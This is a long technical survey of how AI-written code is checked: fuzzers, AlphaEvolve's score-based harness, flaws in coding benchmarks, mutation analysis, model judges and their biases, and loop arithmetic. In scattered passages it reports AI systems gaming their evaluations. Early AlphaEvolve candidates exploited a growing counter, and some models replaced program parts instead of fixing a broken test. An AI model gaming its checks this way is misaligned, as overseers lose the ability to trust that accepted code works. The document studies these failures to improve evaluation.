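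None of the 200,000 random programs failed, so the failure rate for programs of that kind is very probably below 1 in 65,000. But the two fuzzers use only part of the C language, and this estimate doesn't cover the rest. Regehr didn't try to judge whether the fixes were good in any other sense. He thinks the bugs would not have survived if the agents' loop had included the fuzzers from the start.

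Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, argues for using random tests as the main check on agents' work. He used to work at Centaur, a chip company with almost no handwritten tests and no routine code review. It employed about 20 test engineers, as many as it had designers, and ran tests day and night on about 1,000 machines. By his account, it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu finds that a fuzzer written by a current model usually exposes real bugs within minutes, but also leaves out basic cases that a hurried human would have included. Finding those gaps still takes a person or feedback from real users.

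### Loops driven by a score

Some evaluators return a number instead of a pass or fail. Google's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that produces many variants of a program, scores them and builds new variants from the successful ones. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes its input as code that already works but needs to improve on measures the user specifies. The user also provides the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't modify.

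Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* sets out a sequence of three checks:

- Validation looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's core logic. A candidate that fails gets a huge fixed penalty, such as minus one trillion, and skips the more expensive checks.
- Verification runs the candidate in isolation against functional tests and counts how many it passes. A program that passes 80 of 100 tests scores better than one that passes 60, so the search can approach a correct program gradually.
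- Evaluation measures the quantity to improve, such as speed or memory use. Only correct candidates get this far, so a program can't make up for wrong answers by being fast.

The harness then returns an overall score, the measurements behind it, and text from the logs. AlphaEvolve maximises the overall score and uses it to choose which programs to vary next. The log text goes into later prompts to give the model some idea of why earlier candidates failed.

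Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A gain of 1% is worth having at Google's scale, and a benchmark can measure it even though a person reading the code would have trouble seeing it.

Product development rarely has such a number. The work often starts without any working code, and users care about many things that don't trade off at a known rate. Regehr knows of no good automatic measure for architecture, maintainability, needless complexity or the polish of an interface, and fuzzers miss some security faults. Leaving these out of the score is risky because, in Luu's experience, whatever the tests don't protect gets worse quickly once agents are making hundreds of changes a day.

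A poorly designed score can misdirect the search even in mathematics. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve project in which some early candidates exploited a counter that simply grew as the simulation ran.

Trivial code is less likely to score well when the scores measure conflicting goals. Regehr asked Codex to write routines that a compiler uses to work out facts about a value, such as which of its bits must be zero. A routine is sound if everything it reports is true, and precise if it reports as much as possible. A routine that reports nothing is sound but useless, and precision is easy if the reports needn't be true. With tools to check both, Codex wrote better routines than Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in his group's own research. He hadn't limited the code's size, and some of the routines were very long.

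### Tests that pass wrong code and fail right code

OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks show how often tests are wrong even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass hidden tests that came with the original human fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name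 failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For one of these tasks, the original fix had solved three problems with a mathematical function, but the description given to the model covered only one.

OpenAI selected tasks on which a model had struggled, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, even though it had created this version specifically to remove such faults.

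OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Many of the tests were too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

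The audit also found tests that were too weak. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the true figure may be higher.

Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often each benchmark's tests accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. It took 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times and had a model judge decide which patches were right. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the judge could also be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in Terminal-Bench, a set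 of command-line tasks whose official tests tend to accept wrong solutions rather than reject correct ones.

The effect of these errors in a loop depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and the tests have SWE-Bench Pro's error rates. If 500 attempts are right, the tests accept 380 of them along with about 43 wrong ones, so roughly a tenth of the accepted code is wrong. If only 100 are right, the tests accept 76 of them along with about 77 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted code is wrong. Developers therefore have less reason to trust a pass on the hardest jobs, where the generator is right less often, than on routine work.

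Wrong rejections waste rounds and are easily mistaken for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in a set of evaluators, of which 24 rejected good work and 2 accepted bad work. The researchers had initially blamed the model for all but one. One of the lenient checks gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases, so it accepted a circuit design that failed one of 13. The paper suggests inspecting the evaluator when several separately generated programs agree with each other but not with the expected answer. That is a good reason to look, though programs from the same model can agree because they are based on the same misunderstanding.

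### Mutation analysis

Mutation analysis measures whether tests notice faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each copy and runs the tests on all of them. The altered copies are mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of useful mutants that the tests kill:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{mutants that compile} - \text{duplicates} - \text{equivalents}}$$

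The corrected median function had two checks, on the lists 3, 1, 2 and 4, 1, 3, 2. A mutant that leaves out the sorting returns 1 for the first list instead of 2, so that check fails and kills the mutant. A mutant that uses `sorted(set(values))`, which drops repeated numbers, survives because neither list has repeats. The tests are therefore missing a list with repeats, such as 1, 1, 2, where the median is 1 but the mutant returns 1.5.

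Another mutant might change `== 0` to `<= 0` in the function's check for an even length. The remainder is never negative, so the mutant behaves exactly like the original and no test can kill it. Such equivalent mutants don't belong in the score, but they can be hard to recognise in larger programs.

Coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is a much weaker measure. The two median checks both execute every line. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), ten model configurations wrote tests for 100 Python classes, and coverage was near its maximum with every model and prompt. Mutation scores did distinguish the test suites. The choice of model affected the scores nearly four times as much as the choice of prompt, but explained only about 2% of the variation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*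 (2026) found almost no correlation between the number of model-written tests and the mutation score, so writing more tests doesn't reliably help either.

A high score can also mean that the mutants were easy to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compared language models with mutmut, a tool that makes mutants by fixed rules. On HumanEval's short exercises, about 4.4% of mutmut's attempts produced a fault that the existing tests missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 12.2% without access to the tests and 87.8% with access. A generator that can read its tests could likewise write code with faults they miss, even if no one intended it.

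Wrong solutions from real attempts can serve the same purpose as planted faults. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers used two families of models to look for wrong patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, then turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference solution and every patch that the models hadn't labelled wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were. Some of the new tests may therefore reject valid code.

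A more basic limit of mutation analysis is that tests can be very good at detecting changes to a program while missing bugs it already has. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) keeps only tests that pass on the original code, then counts the mutants they kill. If the original code has a bug, a test that exposes it fails, so the filter discards it.

### Tests written by the same model as the code

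When one model writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much the order of writing code and tests matters. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, solve short Python tasks, and kept faulty solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version.

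Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Both sets executed at least 95% of the code's lines on average. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't eliminate the difference. With a self-checking prompt, Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but those tests still detected fewer faults.

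The percentages are low partly because the faults were chosen to be hard to catch, and the five models are not the strongest available. The difference is still large enough to justify writing the tests in a fresh context, before the code exists. But the same model in a fresh context is not an independent tester, and its tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw buggy code, 3.84% of their tests treated the bug as correct behaviour and only 2.98% exposed it. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only 40–50% of generated tests were usable, and that models sometimes added new classes that replaced parts of the program instead of repairing a broken test.

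Programmers disagree about the quality of model-written tests, and Luu thinks their opinions depend on how they tested before. The tests delight people who did almost no testing, but not people who care about it. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes the models' standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

Agents often write test files to see what a program does rather than to check that it is correct. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. On the tasks it solved using test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value. Across all tasks, it created test files in 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 created them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

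When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it again solved 359 of the 500 tasks, though 27 of them were different, and used about 20% more output tokens. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to create test files, it used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, which could be chance. These results suggest that telling an agent to write more tests is a poor substitute for giving it good ones. They don't show that testing is useless, because the agents could still run the projects' existing tests and make quick checks without saving a file.

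A separate agent can write the evaluator without seeing the generator's code. Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the task and its starting files, but no solution, and had it write evaluators. They measured how well these agreed with the official tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With their harness, agreement was 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where the evaluators accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. In a loop, evaluators like these would reject a correct program more often than not, and the generator might then break the program while trying to get it accepted.

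## Evaluating code by a model's judgement

A model can judge a program that has no tests, and it can assess qualities that tests don't cover, such as whether the code is easy to follow. But its verdict is only a prediction about the code, and it can change with the wording of the request or the order in which two candidates appear.

### How a model judge scores code

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of model judges in software engineering. It defines a judge as a model that receives one or more pieces of work, a set of criteria and sometimes a reference solution, then returns a result, which may come with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. A loop needs the suggestions because a score alone gives the generator little to act on.

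The simplest judge scores one piece of code at a time. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, used Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way and hid from it which model had written each piece. The judge gave each piece two scores from 0 to 5, one for relevance to the surrounding program and one for helpfulness. Three people scored 450 of the same pieces. The judge's scores and the average human scores had a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical ordering, but they differed widely on 50 of the 450.

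Other judges compare two candidate programs. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, instructed the judge to solve the task itself, compare both candidates with its own answer, correct any mistakes it found and then state which candidate was better. Comparing candidates suits a harness that must choose among several versions, but it doesn't show when to stop, because the better of two programs may still be broken.

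A stopping decision needs a fixed standard, which a rubric with minimum scores can supply. Here is one that a developer might write for the corrected median function, which passed its two tests but crashes on an empty list:

| Criterion | Minimum (out of 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer for ordinary lists | 5 | 5 |
| Sensible behaviour on unusual input | 3 | 2 |
| Readable code | 3 | 5 |
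| Nothing beyond the request | 3 | 5 |

```
verdict: FAIL
reason: unusual input scored 2, minimum 3
feedback: median([]) raises an IndexError.
          Raise a ValueError with a clear message instead.
```

The average is 4.25, but one score is below its minimum, so the function goes back to the generator. That decision is debatable, because the task never mentioned empty lists and a programmer could reasonably object that the rubric adds a requirement.

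In code review, the judge receives a pull request's title, description and changed lines, and often the rest of the repository. It returns a list of comments, sometimes ranked by severity. A harness that needs a verdict has to derive one from the list, for example by blocking any change for which the judge reports a serious bug.

A judge can do all of this just by reading. An agent judge also gathers evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* introduced this approach and tested it on code generation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only to evaluators that carry out checks and use the results, for instance by opening a file, running the program or following up another agent's objection. This definition includes Rajasekaran's evaluator, which clicked through the application in a browser, but not five copies of a model that simply vote.

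### Measuring reliability

Two error rates describe a judge that passes or fails code:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that the judge passes}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs that the judge fails}}{\text{all correct programs}}$$

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept most incorrect programs. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct, and the judge passes 76 of those and 14 of the 20 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 82% and its false rejection rate is 5%, but its false acceptance rate is 70%.

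Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.82. The judge passes 90% of the programs and 80% are correct, so random verdicts in the same proportions would be right with probability $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Kappa is therefore 0.08 divided by 0.26, or about 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that passed everything would be right 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

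The same formula can measure a judge's agreement with people, but people also disagree with each other. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three expert developers label 60 reviews by an AI agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of them. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, so the correct labels were uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues define a judge's consistency as the share of cases in which it gives the same verdict twice, using the same prompt and settings and a fresh conversation each time. If a judge's two runs disagree on 20% of programs, one of the two verdicts on each of those programs is wrong, so the judge's average error rate is at least 10%. High consistency proves much less about accuracy, since a judge that passes every program is perfectly consistent.

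Some judges often fail to return a usable verdict. In the same experiments, a small Qwen model specialised in code answered in the required format about 99% of the time, but a general-purpose Qwen configuration did so only about 44% of the time and often wrote until it ran out of context. Whoever builds the harness has to decide how it treats a missing verdict, and counting one as a pass would be dangerous.

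### How often judges are right about correctness

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both error rates on more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks. Each task had a correct solution and a buggy one, and the judges couldn't run either. The short prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. The full prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no. On HumanEval the results were:

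| Judge | False acceptance, short prompt | False rejection, short prompt | False acceptance, full prompt | False rejection, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |

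All five judges rejected correct code far more often than they accepted buggy code, and the full prompt made them even stricter. On MBPP, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% of the correct solutions with the short prompt and 62.3% with the full one.

This is a problem for a loop, because the generator needs the explanation. A harness could ask for the verdict alone, then request an explanation in a separate call only if the verdict is a fail. Based on these figures, that would keep the short prompt's lower false rejection rate but accept buggy code slightly more often.

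As with test suites, the damage done by the judge's errors depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are correct and the judge makes errors at the same rates as Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the full prompt. It passes 576 correct programs and almost no wrong ones, so its passes are very reliable. But it also rejects 324 correct programs and about 99 wrong ones, so roughly three quarters of its rejections are mistaken.

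Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 of these mistaken rejections. In 48.2%, the reason was faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14.1% were based on an invented requirement, 13.2% on an alleged boundary error, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Many of these claims would be easy to test. Jin and Chen propose running the original code and the judge's corrected version against the same tests to check whether the correction fixes anything. An even simpler rule would require the judge to supply a failing input, which the harness could run.

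Some of the rejections may be fair. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The researchers examined a set of misjudgments and attributed 27% to ambiguous task descriptions. In a few others, the judge had correctly rejected wrong code that passed the tests.

Most of these judges are old, and Jin and Chen's functions are short. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) used harder problems from programming contests, and all 26 models it tested were much less accurate than models had been on earlier benchmarks. Its 5,352 pairs of right and wrong answers cover writing code, repairing code and writing tests, and the judge must pick the right answer in each pair without running any code. *DevBench* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.66% on *CodeJudgeBench*, where guessing would score 50%.

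### Letting the judge run the code

The best-known evidence for giving judges tools comes from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Cambridge and Apple, took 310 competition problems from the APPS dataset, paired each problem's correct solution with a wrong one by GPT-4, and asked judges which was better. Judges that only read the code chose the correct solution between 26% and 42% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. Executing the code raised this to about 72%.

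The improved judge first decided whether running code would help. If so, it sent each solution to OpenAI's code interpreter, which could write extra tests, run them and draw a conclusion. A model then used these conclusions to choose between the solutions. This raised the score of a judge based on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31% to 71%, and that of a stronger judge, based on GPT-4o with a more detailed prompt, from 38% to 72%.

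The judges' starting score is strange because guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong solutions and none of the correct ones, and all the judges were GPT models. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges preferred code in the style of their own model family. Some of the gain of 30 to 40 points may therefore come from overriding a bias that this dataset happened to bring out. The gain might be smaller if the right and wrong solutions came from the same model.

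Running code didn't always help the judges. On simple HumanEval exercises, where the GPT-4-style judges chose correctly over 97% of the time without tools, using tools reduced agreement by up to 9%. On hard mathematics problems, some judges improved with tools, but the most carefully prompted one did better without them. You et al. also found uneven gains in a comparison of five agent judges on three benchmarks, although those benchmarks mostly measure preferences and give little credit for finding evidence.

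Even with code execution, the judges were wrong about more than a quarter of the competition problems. The tool had to generate its own tests, which had all the weaknesses of model-written tests. A harness with a good test suite can give the judge the results of those tests instead.

### Biases and how large they are

Rajasekaran had to tune Anthropic's evaluator to be less lenient, but Jin and Chen's judges were mostly too strict. The kind of work probably matters. A judge of a short function only has to answer one question about a few lines, while a judge of an application can find a real fault and still pass the whole. In Jin and Chen's experiment, false acceptance was a serious problem only for some combinations of judge and task. On QuixBugs, a set of small algorithms with subtle faults, Mistral's model passed 40% of the buggy programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 22.5%.

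Models also seem more lenient towards their own work. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judged whether test cases were correct. The best model, QwQ-32B, recognised up to 90% of the official cases as correct. When the models judged cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting incorrect cases.

A judge's preference for its own output is harder to measure. The 26% to 42% in Findeis and colleagues' experiment would be a very large effect if self-preference explained all of it. The judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* were more likely to overrate code by models than code by people, and all of them underrated human code. This is consistent with self-preference, but it shows a preference for model-written code in general rather than for the judge's own.

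Zhao and colleagues isolated several biases by leaving the code alone and adding a note about the first of two candidates. They tested every pair in both orders. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the code-writing tasks of *CodeJudgeBench*. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the approximate share of verdicts that went to the first candidate:

| Note about the first candidate | Accuracy when the first is right | Accuracy when the second is right | Verdicts for the first |
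|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 46% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 55% |
| Refined version of the other | 76.7% | 65.5% | 56% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% | 50% |
| Long and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 39% |
| By the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 73.9% | 47% |

With no note, order alone made a difference of about 8 points, with 5 points on repairs and nearly 13 on tests. This judge favoured the second candidate, but others may favour the first. The usual remedy is therefore to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and accept a candidate only if it wins both times.

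A note claiming that a candidate was confident in tone moved about 9% of the verdicts towards that candidate. The note improved accuracy when that candidate was right and reduced it when the candidate was wrong, so average accuracy over both orders hardly changed, and a team that checked only the average would miss the bias.

Many studies report that judges prefer longer answers. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), for example, GPT-4o gave 5 out of 5 to a code summary that listed every step, although the instructions asked for a short one. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, was less likely to choose a candidate when a note described it as long. This tested only a claim about length, and a judge may react differently to code that really is long.

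Telling the judge that its own model family had written a candidate had almost no effect. If self-preference is real, it probably comes from familiar style rather than from a label, so hiding the author's name wouldn't remove it.

The label "refined" matters most for loops, because every version after the first is a refinement. On hard repairs where the second candidate was right, the label reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 36.7%. A harness that asks its judge to compare the old and new versions should therefore not reveal which is newer.

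Larger commercial models can also be misled. When Zhao and colleagues tested a GPT model, a note praising formatting and trivia reduced its accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. In practice, cues like these come from the generator, whose comments and summaries often sound confident. A judge that sees only the code and the original request is exposed to fewer of them.

### A fresh context or a different model

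A new context window prevents the judge from being influenced by the generator's conversation, including its arguments that the code is fine, but doesn't change what the model knows or habitually overlooks. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment with tests, the same models found nearly twice as many faults from a fresh context but still missed three quarters of all the faults.

Using a different model as the judge helps only as far as it makes different mistakes from the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They did so more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and also when both were accurate, so a team that chooses the strongest available judge may lose some of the independence it wanted.

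The choice of which models to pair can matter a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asked models difficult science questions five times each and looked at the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong. Across the four pairs it shows, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of those cases.

Models from different developers can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

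None of these three studies is about judging code, so the right figure for a pair of code judges is unknown. The arithmetic still shows why it matters. Suppose two judges each pass 10% of wrong programs, and the harness accepts code only if both pass it. If the chance of each judge passing a wrong program is $p$ and the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$, the chance that both pass it is

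$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The two judges together would pass only 1% of wrong programs if their mistakes were independent, and 5.5% if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. The second judge also rejects some correct programs that the first would pass. If each judge fails 20% of correct programs, the pair would fail 36% of them with independent mistakes and 28% with a correlation of 0.5.

Besides adding more judges, evaluators can estimate and correct each judge's bias. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a project that did this with five human-labelled datasets to estimate the average quality of a model's answers. Its largest error was 1.2%, half that of the best group of 14 uncorrected models. But such a correction doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong, and a loop has to act on each one.

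A fresh context adds little enough overhead to use every time, and a judge from another developer is a sensible addition for important code. Running the program probably adds more independence than either, because the compiler and the operating system aren't prone to the same errors as the models.

### Code review in real repositories

Developers already rely on model judges every day in code review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests written by agents in popular repositories. Of those with a visible review, 58.77% had reviews only from agents, although maintainers may also have looked at them without commenting.

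*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, is the largest recent test of such reviewers. It used 1,000 pull requests from 98 public repositories, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest the bug was merged and fixed later. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and three models voted on whether any of an agent's five most serious comments described it. The researchers checked 40 reviews by hand, and their judgements agreed with the vote with a kappa of 0.89.

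Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had also caught, and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Yang and colleagues compare this with 50% for humans alone and 82.1% for humans and the agent together. Humans score 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, although they report a similar balance in the data they collected. The 82.1% depends on people still catching everything they caught before. If reviewers relax because an agent has already looked, the real figure will be lower.

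On 800 further changes from two large private repositories, detection rates fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public code, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest may be because the models lacked company knowledge that wasn't in their training data. In the public code, agents also did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and pull requests that fixed bugs. Human reviewers were better than the agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

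The agents could have run the code but seldom did. Opus 5 executed something in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, and agents sometimes trusted a misleading description or comment. With a prompt that encouraged more exploration, agents found up to 5.8% more bugs at 10% higher cost. Using several agents gained 4.7% and cost over five times as much.

Other benchmarks give much lower figures. The best systems in Pereira and colleagues' test, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of 174 known bugs. All of these bugs had escaped the original review and were identified from problems that users reported later. GPT-5-mini also found about a third of the bugs in the equivalent half of Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The higher headline figures therefore seem to come mostly from stronger models and easier bugs.

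Two benchmarks instead measure whether agents raise the same points as human reviewers. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), no model found more than 31% of the issues that people had flagged in 350 pull requests. All eight models did worse when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. This is compatible with the gain from exploration, because an agent that explores can choose what to read, whereas these models were given a fixed prompt.

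*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revised each pull request according to an AI reviewer's comments, and the review counted as successful if the revised code passed. Four review tools together solved about 40% of the tasks. In one task, the human reviewer had objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for no limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. A model judge considered the two comments equivalent, but the revised code failed the test, which required an unlimited field. The problem did remain in the revised code, but any other good solution would also have failed the test.

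A code review tool must avoid false alarms as well as find bugs, because developers stop reading a tool that raises too many. The share of comments counted as right depends heavily on who judges them. Model judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, even though the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test. Most of its comments were apparently reasonable suggestions about matters other than the known bugs.

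*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a trial of a code review tool called RevMate with 59 reviewers and 587 changes at Mozilla and Ubisoft. The reviewers accepted only 8.1% of its comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They accepted about 18% of the suggestions for tidying code but only about 5% of the comments on how it worked. A rejected comment may still be correct but too trivial to pass on.

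Pull requests reviewed only by AI are also merged less often. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that 45.20% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. The study attributes the gap to noisy comments, but maintainers may be reviewing the changes they already want and leaving the unpromising ones to AI.

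## When repeated rounds improve the code

The evaluator judges every attempt in a loop, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates limit how good the accepted code can be and affect how many attempts the loop needs.

### The ceiling on repeated attempts

In the simplest loop, the generator starts from scratch each time and the harness returns the first program that the evaluator accepts. Suppose that every attempt is correct with probability $p$, regardless of what came before. The evaluator accepts correct code with probability $t$ (1 minus its false rejection rate) and wrong code with probability $f$ (its false acceptance rate). An attempt then returns correct code with probability $pt$, returns wrong code with probability $(1-p)f$, and otherwise leads to another attempt. It follows that

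$$\text{share of accepted code that is correct} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

$$\text{expected number of attempts} = \frac{1}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a generator writes a correct program 30% of the time and an evaluator accepts 90% of correct programs. If the evaluator also accepts 20% of wrong programs, the loop makes about 2.4 attempts per task on average, and 66% of the code it returns is correct. If the evaluator accepts only 2% of wrong programs, the loop makes about 3.5 attempts, roughly one more per task, and 95% of the code it returns is correct.

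More attempts can't raise the 66%. Every attempt returns correct code with probability 0.27 and wrong code with probability 0.14, and the ratio is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first. A higher limit only makes it less likely that the loop ends with nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending with correct code within $N$ attempts:

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}\left(1 - \left(1 - pt - (1-p)f\right)^N\right)$$

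| Attempts allowed | Correct code returned, f = 0.2 | Correct code returned, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 43% | 46% |
| 5 | 61% | 77% |
| 10 | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 66% | 95% |

With the lenient evaluator, attempts after the tenth add almost nothing. If it accepted every correct program, the ceiling would rise only from 66% to 68%. A generator that was right 60% of the time would raise the ceiling to 87%.

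### Attempts that fail together

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are much harder than others. Iyengar gives an example using 128 problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The model's measured success rates on each problem give only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

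Coding agents also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how consistent the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same repository issue are, on a scale where 1 means they all end the same way. The score was at least 0.71 in all four settings. Switching harnesses doesn't remove the problem. Qwen3.5 attempted 7,102 tasks in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, and its success rates per task had a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two.

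Unequal difficulty also makes programs accepted in later rounds less likely to be correct. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, and the other half are impossible for this generator. The average success rate is still 30%, and with the lenient evaluator 66% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, as before. But most of the easy tasks soon leave the loop, so impossible ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Only 52% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are correct, 36% on the third and 12% on the fifth. If the loop never gives up, it returns correct code for 44% of the tasks and wrong code for the rest.

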